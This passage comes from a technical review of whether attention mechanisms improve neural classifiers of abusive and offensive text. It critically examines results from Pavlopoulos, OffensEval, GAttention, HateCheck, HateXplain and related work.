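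| None | Attention, scores from word vectors | 97.06 | 97.94 | 74.96 | 78.64 |
| None | Uniform attention | 92.81 | 94.61 | 73.82 | 76.85 |
| Convolutional | Maximum | 97.07 | 97.86 | 71.34 | 77.35 |

On personal attacks, a GRU with uniform attention ranks a random harmless comment above a random attack 7.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a GRU with learned attention. But a GRU that uses only its last hidden state does as well as the one with learned attention. A paper that made only one of these comparisons would therefore have reported either that attention removes two-thirds of the errors or that it has no benefit.

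Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tested a word list. For each word, they computed what share of the training comments containing it had been rejected, then gave each new comment the highest share among its words. This method scored 92.91 on attacks, slightly above the GRU with uniform attention. An earlier system that applied logistic regression to short sequences of characters scored 96.71.

### Why an average loses a short insult

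The GRU computes each hidden state from the previous one by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

where h̃ₜ is the new content proposed at token t and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate zₜ is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh for each token. Where an entry of zₜ is close to 0, the old value in that dimension survives almost unchanged. The network can therefore learn to let an insult in and hold on to it until the comment ends.

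Gating, maximum pooling and attention can all select an insult from the words around it, which a plain average can't do. In the earlier example of dilution, the insult carried evidence of 3 and every other word 0. If the insult is the eighth word of a 38-word comment, the median length in the attacks data, a plain average reduces the 3 to 0.08. If the gate stays at 0.01 for the remaining 30 words, the last hidden state still carries 3 × 0.99³⁰, or about 2.2. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each dimension, so it passes on the full 3 whatever the length of the comment. Attention can do nearly as well if the insult's score is high enough.

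A recurrent network can offset the dilution by carrying information about the insult into other hidden states, but a network that reads from left to right can't do this when the insult is the last word. On attacks, the GRU with uniform attention scored almost the same as a plain average of the word vectors (92.85 and 92.81), which suggests it had learned to make very little use of context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave it the settings they had tuned for the network with attention, so with better tuning it might have scored closer to that network.

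If averaging dilutes the signal from individual words, it should do the most harm where single words reveal the abuse. The word list's scores offer a way to check this. On Wikipedia attacks, where the list scored 92.91, the GRU scored 4.8 points lower with averaging than with attention. On the Greek comments, where the list scored only 61.59 after training on 100,000 comments, the difference was 2.1 points. This pattern fits the prediction, though the two sites differ in language and in many other ways.

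### What is left for attention to do

A network with no recurrent part, which only weights the word vectors, reached 97.06 on attacks, 4.3 points above the plain average and 0.6 below the full network. It gives a word the same attention score in every comment, although the word's share of the total weight still depends on the words around it. So most of what attention adds over averaging here comes from learning which words matter in general. Letting the scores depend on context added 0.37 points on attacks and 0.02 on the Greek comments with full training, which gives only slight support to Yang and colleagues' argument from context.

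Attention has a small advantage over the last hidden state on the Greek comments. Its AUC was higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.14 to 1.43 points. On the large test set, the gain was 1.05 points after training on 100,000 comments and 0.17 after training on 1.45 million. Attention may help when there are too few training examples for the network to learn good gates. However, the eight comparisons come from only two pairs of trained networks, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. On Wikipedia, the differences ranged from −0.04 to +0.07 points.

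They also tested a more realistic arrangement, in which the network accepts or rejects the clear cases and a moderator reviews the rest. They sampled 1,500 Greek comments and had five people judge each one again under normal rules. With about half of the comments left to a moderator, 96% of those that the network with attention accepted deserved to be accepted, and 88% of those it rejected deserved to be rejected. With no moderator, the figures fell to 92% and 48%. On the other test sets, the GRU without attention again came close to the GRU with attention in this arrangement. For a site that can afford moderators, deciding which comments to show them matters far more than the choice between attention and the last hidden state.

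The table doesn't include a GRU with maximum pooling. The convolutional network uses maximum pooling, but it also encodes the text differently, and its results are mixed. It nearly matches the best networks on Wikipedia but does worse than the GRU with uniform attention on the Greek comments, so selection evidently isn't all that matters.

*Identifying Offensive Posts and Targeted Offense from Twitter* (Zhang, Mahata and colleagues, 2019) comes a little closer to the missing comparison, with three networks trained to separate offensive from inoffensive OLID tweets. On the training data, a bidirectional LSTM with attention scored a macro F1 of 0.785, a stacked recurrent network that joined the maximum and the average of its hidden states scored 0.789, and a convolutional network with maximum pooling scored 0.802. The encoders differ here as well, so the ranking proves little, but attention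 had no visible advantage over pooling methods that need no learned weights.

### Telling targeted from untargeted abuse

Those results concern whether a post is abusive at all. In a separate OffensEval 2019 task, Zampieri and colleagues gave teams only offensive tweets and asked them to decide whether each was aimed at somebody. The training set had 3,876 targeted and 524 untargeted tweets, and the test set had 213 and 27. A program that calls every test tweet targeted is right 89% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 0.47. The table shows some of the 76 entries and the organisers' baselines.

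| System | Rank | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1 | 0.755 |
| Ensemble of neural and other models | 2 | 0.739 |
| BERT | 4 | 0.716 |
| Hand-written rules (Zhang and colleagues) | 8 | 0.695 |
| Convolutional network | baseline | 0.690 |
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | 20 | 0.660–0.671 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | baseline | 0.660 |
| Convolutional network with attention | 33 | 0.600–0.638 |
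| Every tweet targeted | baseline | 0.470 |

The LSTM with attention, from the LaSTUS/TALN team, beat the plain LSTM by at most 1.1 points of macro F1. The test set has only 27 untargeted tweets, so classifying one more of them correctly can change the score by more than that. For example, a system that finds 15 of the 27 and wrongly labels 12 targeted tweets as untargeted has a macro F1 of 0.750. Finding one more would raise it to 0.764. The gap between the plain LSTM and the winning system is equivalent to about seven tweets.

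The same team did much better on the kind of target, scoring between 0.560 and 0.569 at telling individuals, groups and other targets apart, against 0.470 for the plain LSTM. This is the most encouraging result for attention in the contest, since one would hope that attention helps find the target. But different teams built the two systems and may well have prepared the text and chosen the word vectors differently, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from attention.

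For the targeted-or-not task, Zhang and colleagues submitted rules instead of their LSTM with attention. They report that the models they trained for the task, in the little time they had, performed much like random guessing in proportion to class frequency. Under the rules, a tweet counted as targeted if it contained any of 100 hashtags or 100 words that were common in the training data, such as "#maga", "antifa" and "liberals". Other rules looked for names and for phrases such as "you are".

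These rules came eighth, although their accuracy of 86.7% was lower than that of the program that labels everything targeted. Zhang and colleagues don't consider the rules robust and suspect that they worked because the organisers had collected the tweets by searching for similar keywords and phrases. The winning entry was also a keyword filter, from a team that came 76th at detecting offensive tweets. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has connected an insult to the person it is aimed at.

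The 2020 contest had a much larger test set, with 850 targeted and 1,072 untargeted tweets. Teams could train on 188,974 automatically labelled tweets, of which 79% were targeted, so a system that had learned to expect targets would be wrong more often on the test. Zampieri and colleagues report that the best of the 41 teams scored 0.746 and the median team 0.575. Most teams were within two points of the winner at detecting offensive tweets, at around 0.91. The results confirm that recognising a target is much harder than recognising offence, but they provide little evidence about attention pooling because the leading systems were transformers.

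### Four newer designs

Contest entries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of attention. That requires comparing the same network with and without it. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several new forms of attention for abusive text. Of the four designs below, all but the oldest, emotion-aware attention, include such a comparison.

*Attending the Emotions to Detect Online Abusive Language* (Safi Samghabadi, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that friends often swear at each other in fun. Its classifier uses DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis from tweets, to find the five emojis that best fit a post, and feeds them into the attention score as a query. This restores the query that additive attention has in machine translation, so the same word can score differently in an angry post and a playful one. The full classifier combines a convolutional network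 with a bidirectional LSTM that uses this attention, and it also passes the emojis straight to the final layers. The table shows F1 on the offensive class for posts from two question-and-answer sites (Curious Cat and ask.fm), a set of insults from a Kaggle competition, and the Wikipedia attacks.

| Network | Curious Cat | ask.fm | Kaggle | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | 63.62 | 54.91 | 72.08 | 79.06 |
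| LSTM, ordinary attention | 64.21 | 55.16 | 68.85 | 77.29 |
| LSTM, emotion-aware attention | 65.22 | 55.27 | 71.05 | 77.05 |
| Convolutional, with emojis | 69.20 | 58.09 | 73.31 | 78.43 |
| Both networks, ordinary attention, with emojis | 69.41 | 58.55 | 75.56 | 78.77 |
| Both networks, emotion-aware attention, with emojis | 70.61 | 59.44 | 74.56 | 78.96 |

Most of the improvement on Curious Cat came from giving the emojis to the final layers, which raised the convolutional network's score by 5.6 points without any attention. In the full classifier, replacing ordinary attention with emotion-aware attention changed F1 by between −1.0 and +1.2. The Curious Cat test set has only about 234 offensive posts, and Safi Samghabadi and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs. They also didn't train the LSTM without attention, so the value of attention itself is unknown. On Wikipedia,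 the plain convolutional network scored highest, though its lead over the full classifier was not statistically significant.

In *Offensive Language Detection with BERT-based Models, by Customizing Attention Probabilities*, Alavi, Nikvand and Shamsfard (2021) changed the attention inside BERT. They gave each token an offensive score between 0 and 1, based on how much more often it occurs in offensive posts than in others. "Idiots" scores 0.88 and "airport" 0.25. Unlike methods that train attention on words people have marked, this one derives its scores from labels for whole posts.

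BERT has a mask that normally stops it from attending to the empty positions at the end of a short text. The mask is 1 for real tokens and 0 for empty ones, and BERT computes

weights = softmax(scores − 10,000 × (1 − mask))

Alavi and colleagues set the mask of each token with a known offensive score to 1 plus that score, which they describe as increasing the model's attention to offensive phrases. Taken literally, the formula adds 10,000 times the offensive score to a token's attention score, so a token whose offensive score is 0.01 higher than another's gets e¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Almost all the attention in every head would go to a single token. Either the method works very differently from its description, or the program handled the numbers differently from the formula.

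Alavi and colleagues retrained three leading OffensEval systems with and without the change. Macro F1 on OLID's offensive-or-not task rose from 0.825 to 0.828, from 0.818 to 0.825, and from 0.814 to 0.834. For the third system, the recall figures and error analysis imply that the change corrected 32 misclassified tweets and introduced 18 new errors. If the change made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The altered versions also benefited indirectly from about 20,000 extra labelled posts, because the researchers used two other datasets to compute the offensive scores.

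The gains in Persian are not valid evidence of an improvement, even though they were 8 to 10 points, far more than the variation between the five folds of the data. Alavi and colleagues computed the Persian offensive scores from the whole dataset, including the posts they later tested on, which gave the altered networks information about the test labels.

### A control with known variation

Jarquín-Vásquez, Escalante and Montes-y-Gómez (2021), in *Self-Contextualized Attention for Abusive Language Identification*, provide the best evidence that attention improves accuracy. They trained a bidirectional GRU without attention and with each of three kinds of attention. The first, token-to-token attention, resembles a transformer's self-attention but compares the hidden states directly. The second uses a learned query, as in the work of Yang and colleagues. The third, their own design, computes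 both and uses the match between the results to set a final round of weights. They repeated each experiment on ten data splits and report the mean and standard deviation of macro F1. The table shows the results for OLID's offensive-or-not task and for a dataset of misogynistic tweets.

| Network | OLID | Misogyny |
|---|---|---|
| GRU without attention | 0.770 ± 0.008 | 0.654 ± 0.010 |
| GRU, token-to-token attention | 0.805 ± 0.008 | 0.665 ± 0.007 |
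| GRU, learned query | 0.825 ± 0.009 | 0.678 ± 0.007 |
| GRU, combined design | 0.842 ± 0.006 | 0.694 ± 0.009 |
| BERT | 0.840 ± 0.008 | 0.691 ± 0.008 |

On two further Twitter datasets, the GRU with the learned query scored 4.4 and 6.6 points higher than the GRU without attention. All these differences except the small gain from token-to-token attention on misogyny are several times the variation between splits. A larger network cannot explain them either, because the paper's equations show that token-to-token attention adds no trainable parameters and the other two designs add only the 128 entries of the query.

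The paper doesn't specify how the GRU without attention combines its hidden states. If it averages them, the 5.5-point gain on OLID from the learned query agrees well with what Pavlopoulos and colleagues found for uniform attention. If it uses the last hidden state, the two papers conflict, because Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that attention added almost nothing over the last state. Averaging seems more likely because the networks with attention end in an average over tokens, and removing only the attention would leave that average. Even the best controlled of these experiments therefore can't establish that attention beats every simple alternative.

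### A controlled test on targeted abuse

Of the four designs, only *GAttention* comes with results on the targeted-or-not task. In that paper, Jarquín-Vásquez, Escalante and colleagues (2025) add a new layer on top of a transformer. It computes one version of each token's vector with token-to-token attention and another with a learned query, then mixes them:

G = z ⊙ Hₛ + (1 − z) ⊙ H꜀

Hₛ comes from the token-to-token attention and H꜀ from the learned query. The gate z is a number between 0 and 1 for each token, so the mixture can differ from word to word. The layer can contain several such units side by side. The table shows macro F1 on OLID's targeted-or-not task, averaged over three training runs. The "2021 design" column shows results for the combined design described above, added to the same transformers.

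| Transformer | Plain | 2021 design | One gated unit | Twelve gated units | Parameters, plain and with twelve units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.693 | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.725 | 109 and 185 million |
| DistilBERT | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.734 | 66 and 106 million |
| RoBERTa | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.749 | 124 and 200 million |
| ERNIE | 0.719 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.769 | 109 and 185 million |

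Twelve units added 3.2 to 5.0 points, and every step from left to right improved the score for all four transformers. This consistency is hard to attribute to luck, but it is also a little surprising, because the test set has 27 untargeted tweets and a gain of this size amounts to two or three of them. Jarquín-Vásquez and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave the best macro F1 but don't say which tweets they used. If they used the test tweets, the scores are too high. They also don't report how much the scores varied between the three runs, and they tested statistical significance only for the offensive-or-not task.

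The control also doesn't establish what caused the gain. The larger versions have up to 69% more parameters than the plain transformers, and they add an ordinary transformer block and an average over tokens as well as the gated attention. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since BERT has 43 million more parameters than DistilBERT and scores only 0.6 points higher. But an extra block of the same size without the gated attention might have produced some of the same improvement, and the experiment did not include one. The plain transformers already contain self-attention, so the experiment measures only the value of adding more.

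The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.615 after further training on the task and 0.481 without it. The researchers compressed the model and let it choose its answers partly at random, which probably lowered both scores. The best average in the table, 0.769 for ERNIE with twelve units, is 1.4 points above the keyword rules that won in 2019, a difference of about one tweet.

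## Whether the benefit carries over to new data and new targets

Nearly all the scores so far come from posts held out from the same dataset used for training. These posts come from the same platform as the training posts, were found with the same keyword searches and often have the same authors. A platform needs a classifier that also works on next year's topics and on abuse of groups that rarely appear in the training data. Attention could help if it learned to find insults wherever they occur, but it could make the classifier worse on new data if it learned to find words that happened to be common in one collection of abuse.

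### A transfer test without a control

Chakrabarty and colleagues, who compared two kinds of attention on held-out posts, also ran one test across datasets. They trained a classifier on tweets labelled for racism and sexism together with tweets labelled for hate speech, counting all three as harassment. On a separate harassment dataset, it had a weighted F1 of 64.50, compared with 72.75 after training on that dataset's own tweets. A program that calls every tweet harmless scores 63.0, so the classifier's lead over it shrank from almost ten points to 1.5.

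A shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop, because the two other datasets had about 21,600 tweets with suitable labels, more than the roughly 18,300 that the harassment data provided for training. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that each dataset defines and collects abuse in its own way.

The classifier transferred badly, but the result doesn't show whether attention helped or hurt, because the test included only one model. Attention would have helped if the same LSTM with uniform attention had scored 62 on the harassment data, and hurt if it had scored 67. The gains on held-out posts don't answer this question either, since a network can make such gains by learning the peculiarities of its dataset.

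### Cross-dataset studies

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's racism and sexism data. A program that only recognised those two users would have a macro F1 of 87%. One person wrote over 90% of the racist tweets in this dataset, which is one of those that Chakrabarty and colleagues used. Some of the improvement on racism that they attribute to the context vector could therefore come from better recognition of that person's style.

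Arango and colleagues re-examined two LSTM-based classifiers with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on these tweets. One used word vectors learned from the test tweets as well as the training tweets. The developers of the other had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Without these errors, macro F1 fell to 73.1% and 79.6%. On a newer set of tweets about women and immigrants, it was 47.5% and 47.2%.

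They then limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. F1 on the hateful class of the newer tweets rose from about 21% to 53% for one classifier and 62% for the other, although the training set was only half as large. These scores overstate the improvement, because about 42% of the test tweets are hateful and a program that flags everything would have an F1 of 59% on that class. Macro F1 rose by 4 and 7 points, a smaller but real gain that came entirely from changing the data.

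The developers of the second classifier also built a version with attention, which Arango and colleagues left out because its reported results were similar. Dadvar and Eckert (2018), in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*, reproduced that version and a bidirectional LSTM that was identical except that it had no attention. On held-out posts, the two models had the same F1 scores for sexism (0.97) and for attacks on Wikipedia (0.96). For racism, the score was 0.97 with attention and 0.98 without it.

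These ties are weak evidence that attention makes no difference, because the same copying error probably inflated the scores. Almost any network can do well on a test that contains copies of its training posts. On YouTube comments, tripling the bullying posts raised the F1 of the network with attention from 0.12 to 0.92.

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained BERT on each of four Twitter datasets and tested each resulting model on all four. Three of the datasets appear earlier in this report, and the fourth is Founta and colleagues' collection of about 100,000 tweets. They reduced the labels to abusive and not abusive. The table shows macro F1.

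| Training data | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

When a classifier is trained on one dataset and tested on another, its score drops by between 2 points (on Founta's tweets) and 41 points (on Davidson's), even with the same architecture. Some pairs of datasets are more alike than others. For example, the search terms used to collect OLID also appear about 6,600 times in Founta's data.

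New target groups are a particular problem. Swamy and colleagues' model trained on OLID labelled 57% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset as inoffensive. OLID is mostly about politics, and a search for a list of sexist terms found only 55 matches in it. A better way of weighting tokens is unlikely to help much if the hidden states contain little evidence of sexism.

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews eight studies of generalisation across datasets. LSTMs lost more than 30 points of macro F1 in some tests, but models without attention, such as logistic regression on character sequences, also did much worse on new data. BERT's scores fell slightly less, but this is weak evidence that attention helps, because BERT also learns from a large amount of general text before it is trained on abuse.

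Their overview of the eight studies lists no comparison of the same network with and without attention. None of the transfer results reviewed here includes that comparison, so they provide no direct evidence that attention helps abuse classifiers generalise to other datasets.

### Group names as false clues

There is some evidence that attention can hurt performance on new data. Yin and Zubiaga report that "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with hate in Waseem and Hovy's data, because it contains complaints about female sports presenters. Names of groups are a more serious problem, since people who insult women or Muslims often mention them. A network trained only on labels for whole posts cannot distinguish the insult from a word like "woman" that describes the victim.

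Attention can make such a mistake worse, because a high weight keeps a false clue from being diluted, just as it does with a short insult. If training has wrongly led the hidden state at "woman" to encode evidence of abuse, a high weight on that state could be enough for the classifier to flag "You are a good woman".

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), whose classifiers did classify that sentence as sexist, come closest to testing this hypothesis in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They trained a GRU, a bidirectional GRU with attention and a convolutional network with max pooling on two sets of tweets, 18,000 labelled for sexism and 60,000 labelled for abuse in general. They tested the networks on 576 pairs of artificial sentences that differed only in a gendered word, such as "man" or "woman". Half of the vocabulary was offensive.

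Their measure adds up the distances between each gender's false positive rate and the overall rate. Because the sentences come in matched pairs, this sum equals the difference between the two genders' rates. The table gives that difference in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for three kinds of initial word vectors.

| Training data | Word vectors | GRU | GRU with attention | Convolutional |
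|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | Random | 13.6 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| Sexist tweets | FastText | 28.4 | 36.5 | 32.7 |
| Sexist tweets | word2vec | 25.4 | 30.6 | 26.3 |
| Abusive tweets | Random | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Abusive tweets | FastText | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Abusive tweets | word2vec | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

On the sexist tweets, the network with attention had a gap 5 to 8 points wider than the plain GRU's, and the extra false alarms fell on sentences about women. Its AUC on held-out tweets was 0.3 to 1.4 points higher, so anyone comparing the two on held-out tweets alone would have preferred the network more prone to this error.

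Park and colleagues suggest that networks that "attend" to certain words, including those with maximum pooling, pick up misleading words as efficiently as useful ones. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the network with attention also processed the text in both directions. On the larger dataset, all the gaps were small, and attention widened the gap with only one of the three kinds of word vectors.

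Changes to the training data and word vectors also reduced the bias sharply. Park and colleagues added copies of the sexist tweets with male and female words swapped, used word vectors with less gender stereotyping, and trained the networks on the larger dataset first. The gap fell to 3.0 points with attention and 5.9 without. The network with attention was now also better at separating offensive from harmless artificial sentences, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.85. So attention seems to amplify whatever cues are in the training data, and it can help once those cues are sound. The corrections lowered both networks' AUC on the held-out tweets by about 3 points.

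### Rewarding attention that spreads

If narrow attention to a few words causes false alarms, forcing a network to spread its attention might prevent them. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tried this with BERT in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. Their method doesn't need a list of group names, unlike earlier methods, which used one to reduce the influence of those names and so failed for any group the list omitted.

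It relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of weights is spread. For token i, the entropy is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. Entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one token, and log n if it is spread evenly over n tokens, or about 3.00 for a text of 20. Attanasio and colleagues average the entropy over all the tokens in a layer and add up the averages of BERT's 12 layers. Training then minimises

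classification loss − α · Σₗ Hₗ

where Hₗ is the average entropy in layer l and α, set to 0.01, controls the strength of the reward for spread attention.

This reward for even attention is surprisingly weak because of how the entropy is calculated. The calculation first averages the attention weights over the 12 heads, then puts the averages through a second softmax. The averages all lie between 0 and 1, so the second softmax makes them nearly equal. In a text of 20 tokens, the entropy can then vary only between about 2.95 and 3.00. Moving from completely concentrated to completely even attention in every layer lowers the loss by about 0.005, whereas a 50% guess at the label gives a loss of 0.69. A small reward can still matter when many attention patterns classify the posts equally well, but it may not have caused all of the improvement that followed.

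They tested the method on tweets labelled for misogyny in English (4,000 for training) and Italian (5,000), and on English tweets labelled for hate against various groups (5,082, 88% of them hateful). Each dataset came with artificial sentences such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___", filled in with 12 to 50 identity words. Half of the sentences for each word were hateful, so the word alone couldn't help a classifier identify the hateful ones.

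The table compares plain BERT, BERT with an earlier list-based correction, and BERT with the reward for spread attention. The first AUC column shows how often a hateful sentence scores above a harmless one when both contain the same identity word, and the second shows how often this happens when their identity words differ. All figures are averages over ten runs, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Classifier | AUC, same word | AUC, different words | Weighted F1, real tweets |
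|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | Plain | 71.0 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| English misogyny | List-based | 78.1 | 76.6 | 57.4 |
| English misogyny | Spread attention | 80.1 | 75.2 | 70.9 |
| Italian misogyny | Plain | 47.3 | 47.5 | 81.6 |
| Italian misogyny | List-based | 45.5 | 45.9 | 80.3 |
| Italian misogyny | Spread attention | 48.6 | 48.7 | 83.3 |
| Various groups | Plain | 69.4 | 67.1 | 64.7 |
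| Various groups | List-based | 56.2 | 55.7 | 76.5 |
| Various groups | Spread attention | 74.3 | 71.3 | 83.1 |

Spread attention improved on plain BERT in every column. On the English misogyny data, the list-based method was slightly better at comparing sentences with different identity words, but it lost 12 points of F1 on real tweets. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from its list, its AUC for the same word fell from 78.1 to 68.6, below plain BERT. The Italian results are poor for every method, since an AUC below 50 is worse than guessing.

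The 18-point gain on real tweets in the last dataset is misleading. Because 88% of those tweets are hateful, a program that labels every tweet hateful gets a weighted F1 of 82.8, almost the same score as BERT with spread attention. On the two misogyny datasets, the gains were 1.3 and 1.7 points.

The effect on false alarms is also less clear than the AUC figures make it look. Attanasio and colleagues report an average fall of 15% in the "false negative rate", but they swap the definitions of false negatives and false positives, and apparently mean harmless posts that the classifier flags. A rough estimate from their F1 scores for the artificial sentences is that, on English misogyny, both plain BERT and BERT with spread attention seem to have flagged a little over half of the harmless sentences. The improvement came from catching more of the hateful ones, about 86% instead of 75%. On the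 dataset about various groups, the share of harmless sentences flagged rose from roughly a quarter with plain BERT to over 90% with spread attention.

Spreading attention made the classifier better at ranking sentences, but it did not reduce false alarms about identity words at the threshold the classifier used. A platform could still benefit by choosing a higher threshold, because a better ranking would let it catch the same number of hateful posts with fewer false alarms.

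The improvement may also come from differences in training. Attanasio and colleagues trained the version with spread attention for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but stopped training plain BERT when its loss on a separate set of tweets had not improved for five epochs. They chose the number of epochs and α for their own method by trying several values. The right control would have been plain BERT trained for the same 20 epochs.

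### Two meanings of spread attention

If the result holds up, it counts against the simple idea that a classifier does better the more narrowly it focuses its attention. But it doesn't contradict Pavlopoulos and colleagues' finding that a GRU does badly with uniform attention, because uniform weights dilute an insult in attention pooling, whereas BERT's self-attention moves information between tokens. Spreading self-attention more widely gives the vector at "girl" more information about whether the rest of the sentence is affectionate or hostile, and the network can still base its decision on a few tokens afterwards.

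The reward also does not single out group names. Attanasio and colleagues listed the ten words with the narrowest attention in each ordinary BERT classifier. For English misogyny, these included "girls", but also "stupid", "shut", "trying" and several obscenities. Words seem to have narrow attention when they appear almost entirely in one class, whether they are real insults or false clues. The method makes the classifier depend less on both, which is sensible when friends swear at each other but could make abuse harder to detect when a slur is the only sign of it.

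Spreading attention may also conflict with using attention as an explanation. Tutek and Šnajder made the attention weights of recurrent networks matter more by keeping each hidden state close to its own word. The method of Attanasio and colleagues instead encourages vectors that mix information from the whole text. It might therefore make a classifier fairer but its attention weights less informative about individual words. Attanasio and colleagues didn't test this.

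### Neutral mentions and other targets

The artificial sentences of Park and colleagues and of Attanasio and colleagues follow a few simple patterns. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides a broader set of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers, divided into 29 functional tests. Each test checks one ability, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a harmless mention of a group. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five annotators checked every case.

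They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. The cases cover women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Abuse aimed at an object, at an individual for other reasons or at an unprotected group such as artists should therefore count as non-hateful. The table shows accuracy on five tests for two versions of BERT and for Perspective, a commercial system from Google's Jigsaw, as of December 2020. The correct answer in every row is "not hateful".

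| Test | Example | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a protected group | "I live with two [group]." | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Positive mention of a protected group | "I love [group]." | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Abuse of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 87.7% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | 27.7% | 55.4% | 84.6% |
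| Abuse of a non-protected group | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 35.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% |

The version of BERT trained on Davidson's tweets flagged a larger share of neutral mentions (79%) than of actual hate (75.5%). The version trained on Founta's tweets flagged 38 percentage points fewer of the neutral mentions. This difference came from the training data, since the two versions have the same architecture, and it was not visible in their macro F1 on held-out tweets, which was almost the same (70.8 and 70.3).

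The errors on abuse of individuals should be interpreted differently, because OLID counts "You make me sick" as targeted abuse and a moderator may well want to see it. A classifier that flags it has detected the hostility but misidentified the kind of target. Both versions of BERT did much better on abuse of things like cauliflower than on abuse of people, so they had learned to distinguish the two to some extent.

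Their accuracy also varied across protected groups. On cases that differed only in the group named, the Davidson version was right 35% of the time for women and 69% to 74% for the other groups. The Founta version was right 37% of the time for disabled people and 74% for gay people.

Röttger and colleagues point out that such tests reveal weaknesses without showing what causes them. They did not vary attention, but HateCheck would make that experiment easy. A researcher could train one recurrent network with learned attention and another with uniform attention on the same tweets, then compare their false alarms on the neutral mentions and their detection of hate against each group. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten languages. But the English cases average only nine words, so the comparison would reveal little about long comments, where attention has the most dilution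 to overcome.

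## Whether attention falls on the abusive words and on the person attacked

Chakrabarty and colleagues proposed measuring how well the highest attention weights match the words people pick out as important, instead of relying on selected heat maps. Several groups have since done this on abusive posts. They trained their classifiers only on labels for whole posts, with no information about which words matter. A good match would make the weights plausible but not necessarily faithful, so some of these studies also ran deletion tests.

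### HateXplain

The HateXplain dataset allows both kinds of test. Mathew and colleagues used lists of abusive terms to find its 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and identified the groups it targeted, such as women, refugees or Jewish people. For posts that the majority considered hateful or offensive, two or three people also marked the words that justified the label.

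The words that annotators marked are an imperfect standard. Their agreement on the labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mathew and colleagues excluded the 919 posts for which all three annotators chose different labels. People who disagree about whether a post is hateful will probably also disagree about which words make it hateful.

Mathew and colleagues compared the words that annotators had marked in each post with the five tokens that a classifier weighted most heavily. They chose five because annotators had marked about that many on average. They measured the overlap in two ways. Token F1 compares individual tokens, combining precision (the share of the top five tokens that annotators marked) with recall (the share of marked tokens that are in the top five). IoU F1 (intersection over union) compares whole stretches of text.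 Two stretches match if they share more than half of all the tokens they contain between them, and the F1 score is calculated from these matches.

Suppose annotators mark "stupid lying clown" in the post "who let that stupid lying clown speak". A classifier that highlights "who", "stupid" and "clown" has precision and recall of 2/3, so its token F1 is 0.67. But each highlighted word is a separate stretch that covers at most a third of the marked phrase, so its IoU F1 is 0. A classifier that highlights only "stupid lying" has a token F1 of 0.80, and its IoU F1 is 1 because that stretch covers two of the three marked words.

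### Attention compared with LIME

Mathew and colleagues compared attention with LIME, which can explain any classifier without access to its internal workings. LIME makes many copies of a post with randomly chosen words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its importance score.

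The table shows the results for a bidirectional recurrent network with attention and for BERT. For BERT, the attention weights are those from the CLS token to the other tokens in the last layer. Higher is better in every column except sufficiency.

| Classifier | Explanation | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
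| Recurrent | LIME | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |

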